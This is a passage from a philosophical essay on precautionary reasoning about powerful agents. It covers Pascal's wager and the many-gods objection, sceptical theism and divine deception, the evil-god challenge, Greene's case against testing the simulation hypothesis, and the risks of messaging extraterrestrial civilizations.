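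The argument that people usually call Pascal's wager drops the 1/2. It lets p be any probability above zero and treats salvation as infinitely valuable, while a, b and c are finite:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | a |
| Wager against God | b | c |

Wagering for God is worth p × ∞ + (1 − p)a, which is infinite. Wagering against him is worth pb + (1 − p)c, which is finite. So we should wager for God even if we think he almost certainly doesn't exist.

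Suppose salvation has a finite value R and wagering means giving up something worth C. Wagering is then worthwhile when the probability p that God exists is greater than C/R. If R is a million times C, the threshold is one in a million, and it approaches zero as R grows without limit. Pascal's argument can therefore work even if God probably doesn't exist, just as the break-even version of the precautionary argument can work even if the stronger agent probably isn't hostile.

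### Many gods

Pascal's table includes only one god. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". The philosopher J. L. Mackie later added that the only true church might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more candidates. For every real number x, there could be a god who likes contemplating x more than anything else.

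These rival gods only make it unclear which god to choose. Michael Martin's "perverse master", mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, is a bigger problem for Pascal, because this god punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If he treats belief in any god as a wager on himself, even the simplest version of Pascal's argument fails, because wagering can turn out worse than not wagering.

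How much the perverse god weakens Pascal's argument depends on whether the prize is infinite. Suppose Pascal's god has a probability of 1% and the perverse god 0.1%. Each gives the same prize to the people he favours, and wagering means giving up 1 unit of value.

| Prize | Value of wagering | Value of not wagering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Infinite | ∞ | ∞ |
| Infinite, with infinite punishment for the others | ∞ − ∞, undefined | ∞ − ∞, undefined |

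With the finite prize, the perverse god reduces the advantage of wagering from 9,999 to 8,999. His probability would have to be almost as high as that of Pascal's god to make wagering the worse choice. With the infinite prize, he cancels the advantage completely, even if his probability is one in a trillion, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is infinity.

The losses people fear from other powerful agents, including the death of everyone alive, are usually finite. A critic who tries to defeat the precautionary argument by imagining an agent with the opposite motives therefore also has to show that such an agent is likely enough to matter.

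Infinite rewards are a problem for Pascal's wager even if only one god is considered. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads still has an infinite expected reward, because half of infinity is infinite. Even a person who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger has some chance of ending up a believer, so by Pascal's arithmetic that choice has infinite expected value too. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek concluded that Pascal's advice doesn't follow from his own premises.

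### Does tradition break the tie?

Defenders of Pascal's wager usually reply that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected value, we should pick the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. This rule also favors belief over tossing a coin to decide whether to believe, since the toss halves the chance of salvation. Jeff Jordan dismisses outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition", and James Franklin argues that the Parisians Pascal was addressing in 1660 took only Catholicism and atheism seriously.

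Tradition counts against Cargile's gods, since nobody has ever reported meeting one, but it doesn't help against Diderot's Imam, who has his own tradition. Paul Saka points out that Pascal's contemporaries knew about Judaism, Islam, Greco-Roman paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined further religions. Many traditions contradict one another, so most must be wrong about something important, and a long history is therefore fairly weak evidence that a particular one is right.

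William Lycan and Schlesinger appeal to simplicity instead. The idea of an absolutely perfect being implies all of God's traditional attributes, whereas an invented god needs extra details to explain its tastes. Even if they are right, the wager works only if God treats wagerers better than other people, and perfection doesn't guarantee that. Nicholas Rescher raised the possibility that a perfect god would forgive everyone. William James suspected that God might withhold the infinite reward from people who believe only to collect it.

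The probability rule rescues a version of the wager. But if every option is infinitely valuable, the size of the reward no longer distinguishes them, and the choice depends entirely on which god is most probable. Pascal was addressing people who could not settle the question by reason, yet under this rule they would need evidence about which gods exist and what those gods want.

### Reasons we cannot see

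Many believers think God has given them such evidence by telling them what he wants and what he will do. Whether they can rely on it depends on how well they understand his reasons for speaking, and according to one popular defence of religion, humans understand God's reasons very poorly.

Sceptical theism is the view that we can't judge whether God has good reasons for permitting evil. It answers an argument that William Rowe published in 1979. Rowe described a fawn trapped in a forest fire. Nobody can see what would justify an all-powerful and perfectly good god in allowing the fawn to suffer, and the world contains many similar evils. Rowe inferred that some of them probably have no justification, in which case God doesn't exist. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that we shouldn't expect to see God's reasons, because our wisdom is to God's roughly what a one-month-old baby's is to an adult's.

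In *The Father of Lies?*, Hudson compares looking for God's reasons for allowing terrible evils to hunting for rabbits. A pest-control team searches 60% of a garden, finds nothing and declares the garden free of rabbits. But part of the garden lies under a tarpaulin too heavy to lift, which is just where a rabbit would hide. Searching more of the open ground wouldn't help. In the same way, God's reasons may be too complicated for human minds, so our failure to find them is little evidence that they don't exist.

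### A god who might be lying

The philosopher Erik Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, turned this modesty against revelation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If sceptical theism is true, our failure to think of a good reason for God to lie doesn't show that he has none.
2. If we can't rule out such a reason, we don't know anything for which God's word is our only evidence, unless we have grounds to think that God wouldn't act on the reason.
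3. We have no such grounds.
4. So if sceptical theism is true, we know nothing on God's word alone.

Sceptical theists must give up either their answer to Rowe or their claim to know that divine promises are true. These include the promise that all who believe in Christ will have eternal life, which is the infinite prize in Pascal's table.

Even a perfectly good God might deceive us. Hudson grants from the start that God exists, is perfectly good, knows everything and has really spoken. But people sometimes lie to a friend to prevent a disastrous mistake, and most of us think they are right to. If deceiving humanity would bring about some great good, a perfect god might even have a duty to do it.

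In *Sceptical theism and divine truths*, Aaron Segal (2011) objected that believers can trust God without relying on their failure to find a reason for him to lie. They might trust him because most assertions are true, because his earlier statements proved true, or because lying is wrong and he is morally perfect. They might also think that testimony deserves belief unless something counts against it. Similarly, in *Scepticism about the argument from divine hiddenness*, McBrayer and Swenson (2012) noted that we reasonably believe other people, even though people have deceived us before and we often can't tell when they are doing it.

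Stephen Law (2014), in *Sceptical theism and a lying God*, replied with an example. Sally tells you something, and you then learn that she drew a ball from an urn before speaking. If the ball was black she lied, and otherwise she told the truth. You have no idea how many of the balls are black. You can't go on believing her just because people are usually honest, since her honesty depended on a draw to which you can't assign a probability.

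A good record doesn't restore trust either. Suppose Bert makes ten claims and you confirm seven of them. Normally you would believe the other three. But if you can't assign any probability to his being a con man, he might have told you the seven truths to make you believe three lies. Moral perfection doesn't help, because a morally perfect being will lie whenever lying is the right thing to do.

The dispute is over whether God is more like Sally or an ordinary stranger. It is sensible to trust strangers because we have a rough idea of how often they lie and why. Sceptical theists who decline to assign any probability to God's having hidden reasons seem to be like someone who knows about the urn. They could insist that an unknown chance of a lie doesn't undermine their trust. But Law, following John Beaudoin, notes that by the same reasoning an unknown chance of a hidden justification doesn't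 undermine Rowe's conclusion about the fawn.

Sceptical theism might also cast doubt on too much, since a god with hidden reasons to deceive us in words could also have hidden reasons to deceive us through our senses. Joshua Seigal argues in *Skeptical Theism, Moral Skepticism, and Divine Deception* (2010) that sceptical theists have no grounds for ruling out deception on the largest possible scale. Michael Bergmann, a leading sceptical theist, replies that we know the physical world is real without first working out what God might have reason to do. That may be a good defence of perception, but it gives little support for trusting a promise about the afterlife, where God's word is the only evidence.

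Wielenberg has since changed the argument. In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg (2025) accepts that modest versions of sceptical theism, which claim only that the goods we know about may not be a fair sample of all the goods there are, don't undermine revelation on their own. Wielenberg now argues that two claims together undermine it. The first is that the huge number of unexplained evils suggests we rarely understand why God does anything, and the second is that scripture shows God deceiving people about the future. For example, Jesus told his disciples that their generation would not pass away before the end came, and early Christians expected to see it.

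A customer can normally assume that a waiter won't poison her coffee, but not if he has already poisoned and deceived other customers for reasons she can't understand. Wielenberg thinks that the claims that God has deceived people and that we can't understand his reasons weaken our grounds for trusting him much more together than either does alone. If we understood God's reasons, we could often tell when he was likely to deceive us, and if he had never deceived anyone, we could perhaps rely on his record.

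This version is easier to accept because it gives a positive reason for doubt. But it is narrower, since it covers only predictions, and it depends on a disputed reading of scripture. Many Christians hold that the events Jesus described have already happened, or that he never meant they would happen within his listeners' lifetimes, and non-Christians can say he was wrong.

### Losing trust without gaining fear

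These doubts about God's promises are what Wielenberg calls an undercutting defeater. They take away the support that testimony gave a belief without supporting the opposite belief. Once you know about the urn, you should believe neither what Sally said nor the reverse. Likewise, a Christian who stops trusting the promise of eternal life has gained no reason to expect damnation.

Suppose we put the probability that a powerful agent is harmful at 5%, and the agent then promises to treat us well. If a harmful agent would be just as likely as a harmless one to make that promise, the promise isn't evidence either way, and the probability stays at 5%. We would need separate evidence of bad motives to raise it. The promise therefore doesn't change the result of the precautionary argument. Refusing is still better if the break-even probability is 1%, and still worse if it is 10%.

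### Could the creator be malevolent?

The world is the obvious evidence about the purposes of a god who made it. In his evil-god challenge of 2010, Law asks why a wholly good creator should be much more reasonable to believe in than an equally powerful and knowledgeable one that is wholly evil. Most people dismiss the evil god because the world has too much good in it. But it also has a great deal of evil, and the usual explanations of why a good god would allow evil can be reversed to explain why an evil god would allow good. Where a theist might say that God allows danger because nobody could be brave without it, a believer in the evil god could say that he allows love because nobody could grieve without it. Law aims to discredit both beliefs, since if the two gods are about equally probable and the evil one is absurd, the good one must be very improbable too.

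Page and Baker-Hytch, in *Meeting the evil god challenge*, try to break the symmetry, first by questioning whether an evil god is possible. On one old theory, evil is only the absence of a good that ought to be there, as when a bad knife fails to cut. A being that is wholly evil and depends on nothing else would then be impossible. Collins, in *The evil-god challenge*, answers that good could equally be described as an absence of evil. Page and Baker-Hytch reply that the best case for the theory comes from how we use the words "good" and "bad", and that Collins can't reverse this. They add that if God's will or character determines what is good, nothing could make God evil. The more likely such theories are, the less likely an evil god can be. If their combined probability is 60%, his can be at most 40%.

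This may answer Law, but it gives little reassurance about what a god will do. If whatever God wills is good, then a god who wills that everyone be tortured is good, even though people would suffer just as much. On a more reassuring theory, nobody can want something without thinking it good, so a being who knows exactly what is good will never want what is bad. But this theory is disputed, and even if it is true, Hudson's point that a good god might have to deceive us still applies.

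Page and Baker-Hytch also argue that a good god would be more likely to create conscious beings. Such a god would want others to love, while an evil one might be so full of hatred, including self-hatred, that he preferred to be alone. If a good god had, say, a 90% chance of creating conscious beings and an evil one a 60% chance, their existence would shift even odds between the two gods to 60% to 40% in favor of the good one. But these are guesses about divine psychology, and an evil god might well want victims. Theists who rely on such guesses also can't easily answer Rowe by saying that God's reasons are beyond us.

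The balance of good and evil in the world is weak evidence too. It rules out a god determined to cause as much pain as possible at every moment, or as much pleasure. For less extreme gods, much depends on whether there is more good than evil. Many theists find it obvious that there is, but Law gives such impressions little weight. Page and Baker-Hytch object that Law relies on a similar impression when he says the amount of good in the world makes an evil god absurd.

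In *Why not believe in an evil God?*, Scrutton (2016) appeals instead to a theory on which practical considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. That could make it reasonable to believe in a good god and not an evil one, but it wouldn't help us judge which of them is more likely to have made the world.

Even if an evil god were exactly as likely as a good one, it wouldn't be a serious danger, since on Law's argument both are very improbable. His challenge also leaves out a creator who is indifferent to us. Such a creator would explain the mixture of good and evil without appeal to hidden purposes, and would have no interest in being worshipped.

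## Simulators who might switch us off

If our world is a computer simulation, the people running it have godlike power over us, though they may have ordinary motives and limited computers. The main reason to take them seriously comes from Bostrom (2001), who argued in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* that at least one of three statements is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can simulate its own history in detail, civilizations that can do this almost never do, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. The argument assumes that computers can support conscious minds. If even a few civilizations ran many simulations of their past, simulated people with experiences like ours would greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, so we should expect to be simulated. Bostrom doesn't choose between the three statements. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*,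 reports that the philosopher David Chalmers puts the chance that we are simulated at roughly 25%.

### Greene's case against testing

In 2012, physicists at the University of Washington proposed a way to test whether we live in a simulation. Physicists often simulate nature on a grid of separate points, and if our universe ran on such a grid, the most energetic cosmic rays reaching Earth might show signs of it. Zohreh Davoudi, one of the proposers, describes looking for signs that spacetime isn't continuous in Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) also suggests looking for rounding errors in the laws of physics and shortcuts that save computing power.

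In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene thinks that tests of whether we live in a simulation may be too dangerous to run. He argues that historians could use simulations of the past to find out what would have happened if things had gone differently. To learn what caused the First World War, they would need a great many runs with different starting conditions, whereas someone who wanted to experience the war for fun would need only one or a few. So Greene thinks that if we live in a simulation, it is at least as likely to be for research as for entertainment.

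A research run is useful only while the people in it behave as unsimulated people would. If they find physical evidence that their world is simulated, and this changes the course of their history, the run no longer shows how an unsimulated history would have gone. The researchers might then end it, much as programmers today usually stop and restart a faulty program because that is simpler and safer than repairing it while it runs.

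In the newspaper article *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Greene (2019) compares a simulation whose inhabitants learn they are simulated to a drug trial, which researchers have to cancel if the patients learn who is getting the placebo. The comparison explains why simulators might lose interest in us, but researchers who cancel a trial don't kill the patients. Greene considers whether the simulators might move us to some kind of paradise when they end the run. He thinks we can't predict their morals well enough to count on this, and likens the idea to speculative theology.

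He makes two exceptions. Philosophical arguments about simulation are safe, because people in an unsimulated world would come up with the same ones. A test would also be harmless if the simulators had set up the simulation to study what happens when people find out they are in one.

### Boring and shocking results

Greene compares testing with playing a round of Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. In what Greene calls the "boring" result, the gun doesn't fire, and the player has weak evidence that it is empty. In the "shocking" result, the gun fires, which proves that it was loaded but kills the player.

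Even if cosmic rays look normal, we could still be in a simulation, because the simulators may have used a method that leaves no trace in them. Better instruments wouldn't solve this problem, since, as Chalmers told Scientific American, any evidence that we are not in a simulation could itself be simulated. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin et al., 2019) describes a 2018 test that also found no sign of a simulation. It measured the small errors that radiation causes in computer memory. If the radiation came from the simulators' world, moving a computer underground in ours should make no difference. The errors became much rarer in a shielded bunker, so they come from our own world, which may still be a simulation.

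An anomaly of the right kind would show conclusively that we live in a simulation, because it would either reflect how a computer produces our world or be an illusion programmed by the simulators. The test therefore yields important knowledge only in the case where it might also get us killed.

Greene gives no figures, but his claim about expected value is easy to illustrate. Let s be the probability that the test exposes a simulation, and t the probability that the simulators then end it. Learning the truth and surviving is worth K, termination costs L, and the boring result is worth nothing. The expected value of testing is

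s × [(1 − t)K − tL].

This is negative when t is greater than K/(K + L), the break-even probability when the gain is knowledge. If K is 1 and L is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. If we take Chalmers's 25% and assume the test would expose one simulation in 100, s is 0.25%. With a 10% chance of termination after a discovery, testing is worth 0.0025 × (0.9 − 100), or about −0.25.

The threshold doesn't depend on s. Someone who thinks we almost certainly don't live in a simulation should expect a much smaller loss from testing, but still a loss. This changes if the boring result has some value of its own, as it would if the experiment taught physicists something else about cosmic rays. In the example, that knowledge would have to be worth about a quarter as much as discovering that we live in a simulation to offset the expected loss. If s were one in a million, a ten-thousandth as much would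 be enough.

Greene also appeals to a rule he thinks scientists already accept, that they should not run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. He believes that if safety reviewers had found even a 0.001% chance of the Large Hadron Collider causing a giant implosion, the work would have continued only if the rewards were extreme. The test in the example has a 0.025% chance of ending the world.

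### Margaret's program

Greene argues separately against running detailed simulations of our own past. He imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who writes a program to simulate her earlier life millions of times with small variations. The simulated Margarets can't tell that they are in a simulation. To prevent endlessly nested simulations, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run such a program herself, and lets the others live a natural lifespan. Once the program is finished, Margaret has to decide whether to run it.

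In Greene's model, running the program is worth 1 if Margaret is real and −1 if she is simulated. Not running it is worth 0 either way. He deliberately makes the research as good as her death would be bad, an assumption that favours running the program.

Her decision is also evidence about whether she is the real Margaret or a simulated one. The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the real one, so if she decides to run the program, the real Margaret probably did too. There would then be millions of simulated Margarets and only one real one, and the expected value of running the program would be close to −1. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what we should expect if we learn that we will do it, so on this theory she should not run the program.

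Under causal decision theory, only the act's effects matter, and she may have no stable answer. With these payoffs, running the program is better if she thinks the chance that it would terminate her is below 50%. But the more certain she is that she will run it, the more certain she should be that she is in a simulation and will die. If she becomes confident that she won't run it, the danger seems to disappear, which gives her a reason to run it. Greene still finds running it intuitively irrational.

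If Margaret expects to refrain from running the program for reasons that the real Margaret would share, she can conclude that nobody has run it and that she is real. Greene thinks similar reasoning may apply to civilizations. They should refrain from simulating their ancestors, and if they all refrain for the same reasons, we probably don't live in a simulation.

This inference depends on our simulators thinking roughly as we do. Turchin and colleagues believe the simulators are more likely to be aliens than our descendants, in which case our decisions are weaker evidence of theirs. Also, in a large enough universe, some civilizations would take the risk.

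Margaret's example also weakens the case against testing. If civilizations learn not to simulate their ancestors, s is very small, and even a minor benefit from a boring result could justify the experiment. Greene's warning about tests is therefore urgent only if many civilizations ignore his warning about simulations.

### Pascal's wager and the rest of technology

Greene most often hears the objection that he has reinvented Pascal's wager. He replies that his stakes are finite, so a very improbable rival possibility can't undermine his argument as a rival god undermines Pascal's. The dispute is an ordinary one about probabilities and stakes. Someone certain that we don't live in a simulation can also accept Greene's argument, since they have no reason to run the test.

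This answers the objection, but Greene then needs evidence for his probabilities. He cites how researchers and programmers behave today, which is more evidence than Pascal claimed to have but weak support for a claim about beings who can simulate a world.

The other objection, which Greene calls the "bad company" objection, is a version of the overreach objection. Every new technology adds to the computing power needed to simulate us, as do population growth and the exploration of other planets. If we should avoid running simulations because they might overload the simulators' computer, perhaps we should avoid these too.

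Greene answers that most technology needs a limited amount of computation. A giant computer that proves theorems needs a large amount, but one the simulators could predict. Even a computer that simulated billions of euphoric people would have a limit. But a simulation of history that reaches the present will contain people who want to run simulations of history, and those simulations will contain more such people. The computation needed grows without limit unless somebody intervenes, and the simplest way to do that is to stop the program.

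Given this distinction, nested simulations are a special danger, but other activities aren't necessarily safe. If the simulators' computer is nearly full, even a bounded demand could exceed its capacity. Turchin and colleagues mention the Bitcoin network, which performs an enormous number of calculations that a simulator couldn't easily approximate.

It also doesn't protect the argument about tests, which doesn't concern computing power. A telescope or particle accelerator built for other purposes might also reveal that we live in a simulation. If the mere possibility of finding out is a reason to stop, much of fundamental physics has to stop too. Greene can avoid this conclusion by pointing out that ordinary physics is valuable even when it finds no sign of a simulation, and is probably less likely to expose one. But then he is weighing risks against benefits, and the possibility of termination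 doesn't settle the question by itself.

### Four reasons not to worry

Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, lists ways we might cause a shutdown. He cites the philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Latham for the view that finding out we live in a simulation isn't one of them. Their 2022 reply to Greene presents a series of arguments, each meant for readers unconvinced by the previous one.

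They first question whether the simulators care only about unsimulated worlds. If simulation is common, there may be several layers of it, with simulated civilizations running simulations of their own. Let n be the number of layers, counting the unsimulated world. We could be in any of the n − 1 simulated layers, and our simulators are unsimulated only if we are in the layer directly below the unsimulated world. If all the simulated layers are equally likely, the chance of this is

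1/(n − 1).

It is 100% with two layers, 50% with three, and 10% with eleven. Simulators who suspect they are simulated themselves would want to know what happens to a civilization that discovers it is in a simulation. They might even end runs in which the civilization seems unlikely to discover this.

The formula depends heavily on treating the layers as equally likely. Suppose the unsimulated civilization runs 1,000 simulations and allows only ten of them to run ten simulations each. Then 1,000 of the 1,100 simulated civilizations have unsimulated simulators, so the chance of having unsimulated simulators is about 91%, not the 50% that comes from treating the three layers as equally likely. If all 1,000 ran 1,000 simulations each, the chance would be about 0.1%. Restrictions on nesting are quite plausible. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) expects that simulators could prevent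 simulated civilizations from using too much computing power, so that most of them never run real simulations of their own.

But Braddon-Mitchell and Latham don't need the exact figure. Unsimulated simulators can't be certain that nobody is simulating them, so they too might be curious about a successful test.

They next argue that the discovery would hardly affect ordinary life. Greene himself accepts that trees and hands would still exist if they turned out to consist of computation. People would still have to deal with wars, pandemics and climate change, and a climate scientist would have no new reason to change careers. Billions of people already believe that an agent created the world. If the simulators want to know how a society handles climate change, they could still learn that from the simulation.

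This may be right, but it is a guess about psychology. Belief in a creator has influenced laws and wars, although Braddon-Mitchell and Latham suspect that the cultural history of religions explains more of this than the belief itself. A discovery that carried a risk of sudden termination might also affect people differently from a traditional religion. Greene's argument requires only a significant effect on history.

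Braddon-Mitchell and Latham argue that even if we discovered we were in a simulation, it would still give the simulators information about a world like theirs. The same events could happen in an unsimulated world, where a faulty instrument or a mistaken theory might convince everyone that they live in a simulation. By watching how we react to our discovery, the simulators could learn how unsimulated people would react if they came to the same belief by mistake.

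That shows the run would be useful for something, but not necessarily for the simulators' purpose. If they were studying how world wars affect political systems, a society preoccupied with its simulators might be useless to them. Whether they let the run continue would depend on how many resources it used and whether anyone else wanted the data.

Finally, a successful test might crash the program or alter the simulated laws of physics. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham reply that this would be very bad programming, and that a badly written program could fail at any time for many other reasons. They see no reason to think tests are especially likely to cause a failure.

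They claim that a test would be dangerous only if all of their arguments failed. This is too strong, because even if simulators are as likely to want a discovery as to dislike one, some will still dislike it. Their opening argument, if it succeeds, balances the danger of testing against a danger of not testing, but removes neither.

### When caution forbids both options

Someone who accepts that termination is very unlikely might still oppose the test by appealing to a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any choice that could possibly lead to catastrophe. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham reply that the simulators might instead want us to run the test, and might end our world if we don't. The principle therefore forbids both running the test and not running it, though we have to do one or the other.

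This reply is decisive against an appeal to mere possibility. It is an unusually clear case of the symmetry objection because both choices risk exactly the same loss, so the principle also fails Steel's consistency test.

It doesn't refute someone who thinks that one of the two disasters is more probable. Let u be the probability that the simulators will end our world if we don't test, and suppose that we do live in a simulation that the test would expose. Not testing now has an expected cost of uL, so refusing to test is better only when

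t > (K + uL)/(K + L).

With K at 1, L at 1,000 and t at 10%, as before, the results are:

| Chance of termination if we don't test (u) | Break-even value of t | Better choice if t is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | Don't test |
| 5% | 5.1% | Don't test |
| 10% | 10.1% | Test |
| 20% | 20.1% | Test |

When L is this large, the choice depends almost entirely on whether t or u is higher. If both are 10%, the value of the knowledge makes testing narrowly the better option. Greene's argument therefore holds if he can show that simulators are noticeably more likely to punish a discovery than a failure to look for one.

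Simulators who want us to run the test might end the simulation once they have the result. Turchin and colleagues list a finished task among the reasons a simulation might be terminated, and Saad points out that winning could end a simulation built as a game. Simulators still waiting for the result would have a reason to keep us running. Waiting also leaves us free to run the test later, whereas we can't undo a discovery once we've made it.

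On the other hand, simulators could get bored with a civilization that refuses to investigate its own nature. The economist Robin Hanson advised people in 2001 to be entertaining in case they live in a simulation. Greene also mentions that simulators might reward us for finding out that we are simulated, which would raise K, but he knows of nobody who has seriously defended testing on those grounds.

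Turchin and colleagues argue that most benevolent simulators wouldn't recreate a past full of dying children, so ours are probably more or less indifferent to suffering. They allow that a kind simulator might switch off people's consciousness during intense pain. Indifferent simulators would be more willing to end a run that had stopped being useful, but we can't infer from their indifference whether a discovery would make our run useless.

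Overall, t is probably somewhat higher than u. This favours not testing if the difference is more than about one part in 1,000, but the estimate relies on guesses about what simulators would want to study. The size of L is also uncertain. Saad observes that a shutdown could be better than letting the future continue if that future would contain far more suffering than happiness.

### Simulators who read the newspaper

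Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Don't Fear The Simulators* responds to Greene's newspaper article. It argues that simulators who would end the world because we had found out we were simulated must be watching us closely enough to notice. They would then also know about the experiments in advance, since the plans had appeared in *The New York Times* years earlier. Simulators who can create a universe could respond by correcting the cosmic rays or making the instruments give the wrong readings.

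Alexander adds that we are unlikely to be the first simulated civilization to think of this. If simulators run thousands or millions of worlds, many will have reached the same stage, and it would be strange for the simulators to keep destroying them instead of fixing the problem. An unsimulated civilization would probably also wonder whether it was in a simulation, so a realistic history should include people who ask the question.

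The objection that simulators could falsify the test's result is stronger than the objection that they might want us to find out we are simulated, because it holds even if they want to keep us ignorant. Greene has argued that large alterations, such as new laws of physics or different human desires, would ruin a simulation run for research. But a false reading on one instrument is a small alteration. It would also make the simulation more realistic, because an unsimulated civilization that performed the test would normally find no evidence of a simulation.

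The remaining danger comes from simulators who don't want us to know we are simulated and would notice if we found out, but fail to prevent it. An automatic program might monitor a simulation run with few resources and stop it as soon as its inhabitants behaved strangely. Alexander thinks careless monitoring is unlikely, because anyone who can simulate billions of people also has the resources to supervise them carefully. Turchin and colleagues add that simulators could rewind a run to before the discovery and correct the fault. That would preserve the simulation, but everyone in it would lose whatever had happened since.

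Bostrom agrees with parts of both positions. He thinks that, for Greene's reason, we should probably not run a test that would clearly show whether we live in a simulation. But he doubts that anyone could design one, since the simulators could fake the results or edit the memories of people who had seen something suspicious. He also sees little reason for them to use the crude grid that the 2012 proposal would detect, since human physicists already have techniques that remove the telltale pattern.

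If Bostrom is right, the argument about testing matters less than it first appeared. Simulators who can hide the truth make the test safer but less informative. That lowers s, so the decision depends mostly on what else the experiment might teach us. Edge (2024), in *Testing the Simulation Hypothesis*, likewise finds that the fear of termination is warranted only on some versions of the simulation hypothesis.

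Alexander takes the danger of using too much computing power more seriously, and Turchin and colleagues rank it as the most probable cause of termination. Faking a measurement wouldn't solve that problem, because the simulators would still have to supply the computing power. But they could limit our computers instead of ending the run, and Bostrom notes that ending it wouldn't necessarily end the lives of the people in it.

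Hanson suggested in 2001 that simulators tend to end a simulation when enough of its inhabitants become confident that they are in one. People have discussed the idea publicly since then, and the world hasn't ended. Turchin and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that our simulators, if we have any, tolerate the discussion. They consider it weak because only people in a world that survived can look back, which also limits what we can infer from having avoided nuclear war.

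## Sending messages to extraterrestrial civilizations

An extraterrestrial civilization, unlike a god or a simulator, might not know that we exist, so people can still try to stay hidden from it. Messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) deliberately gives up some of that concealment by transmitting signals to other stars in the hope that somebody will notice and perhaps reply. Some astronomers call it active SETI, to distinguish it from the ordinary search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which people only listen for signals.

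### What people have sent

Soviet scientists sent a message in Morse code to Venus in 1962. In 1974 the astronomers Frank Drake and Carl Sagan used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a simple picture of humans and their planet, made of 1,679 digits, towards the star cluster M13. The picture will take about 25,000 years to arrive. The scientist and novelist David Brin explains in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that both messages were demonstrations for people on Earth, since one target was lifeless and the other very far away.

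Later senders wanted their messages to be received. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar exploration, credits the Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev with the "Cosmic Calls" of 1999 and 2003, sent from a 70-metre dish at Evpatoria in Crimea. Researchers, companies and members of the public have made more than 20 attempts since Arecibo, according to Sapiens.

John Billingham, who once ran NASA's SETI programme, and the microwave specialist James Benford worked out who could have received the 1999 call. A signal's intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a listener twice as far away needs four times the collecting area. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, give these ranges for the slower of its two transmission speeds:

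| Listener's telescope | Can read the message | Can notice the signal |
|---|---|---|
| A 70-metre dish like the sender's | 3 light years | 108 light years |
| An array like the planned Square Kilometre Array | 19 light years | 648 light years |

The second range is longer because a listener can add up the energy received over four hours, but doing so blurs the digits together. Zaitsev's targets were between 32 and 70 light years away. Listeners there with telescopes like these might detect the transmission, but they couldn't read the greeting.

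### Older and stronger listeners

Humans have had radio for only about a century, so any civilization that receives our messages has probably had it longer. Suppose that civilizations with radio appear at a steady rate and each lasts 10,000 years. Their ages are then spread evenly over that range, and 99% of them have had radio longer than we have. If they last a million years, the figure is 99.99%. The inference is weaker if most civilizations destroy themselves soon after inventing radio, but then few would be around to hear us. *The Search for Technosignatures* adds that about 86% of the galaxy's stars formed before the Sun.

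Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, point out that even a civilization younger than ours would probably need better technology than ours to contact us, because we can't yet travel or converse between stars. They conclude that the other side would decide how contact went and that we would almost certainly lose a fight.

Distance narrows this power gap somewhat. Sending a question to a planet 50 light years away and getting an answer would take a century, and some researchers think such delays would make an interstellar war too hard to coordinate. But a civilization that wanted only to destroy us might not need much coordination.

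### The case for silence

The best-known warning came from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in a television programme. According to Billingham and Benford, he said that a much older civilization might be able to use all of its star's energy or travel huge distances in moments, and he recalled what happened to the peoples of the Caribbean after Columbus landed. Billingham and Benford accept that whoever receives a message could equally be kind. They still want a moratorium on sending messages until an international debate reaches a consensus, because nobody can say that the risk is zero.

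They also argue that we lose little by staying silent, because we can listen instead. By their estimate, a transmitter that could reach 1,000 light years would cost at least $1.2 billion. For about $2 billion, the Square Kilometre Array could search the whole galaxy for similar transmitters, with no need to wait centuries for a reply. Listening keeps D small in the break-even formula because it offers some of the benefits of contact without the exposure.

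Listening carries some risk too. Baum and colleagues mention signals that could damage our computers or persuade us to build something dangerous. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, discuss Wisian and Traphagan's argument that governments might come into conflict over who controls communication with the extraterrestrials. But METI has its own dangers, and would bring these too if anyone answered.

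Brin finds Hawking's scenario far-fetched and says that none of the main critics of METI thinks an invasion likely. He argues only that harm from a distance is physically possible. A civilization could send an antimatter rocket towards a planet at a tenth of the speed of light, or a probe already in our solar system could steer asteroids towards Earth. Brin also wonders whether other civilizations are quiet because they know something we don't.

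He asks for a broad public discussion before anyone transmits, modelled on the Asilomar process, in which geneticists agreed on safety measures for their own research. He allows that the discussion might find the danger small enough for METI to go ahead. His proposal is much weaker than the precautionary argument, under which we shouldn't transmit until we know the listeners' motives.

### The case for sending

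If every civilization listens and none transmits, nobody hears anything. Douglas Vakoch, president of METI, an organisation that promotes messaging (BBC Science Focus, *Dr Douglas Vakoch on sending messages into space for aliens*), has argued that the younger civilization should transmit first. An advanced civilization may no longer leak radio waves or send messages in our direction, but it could probably detect ours.

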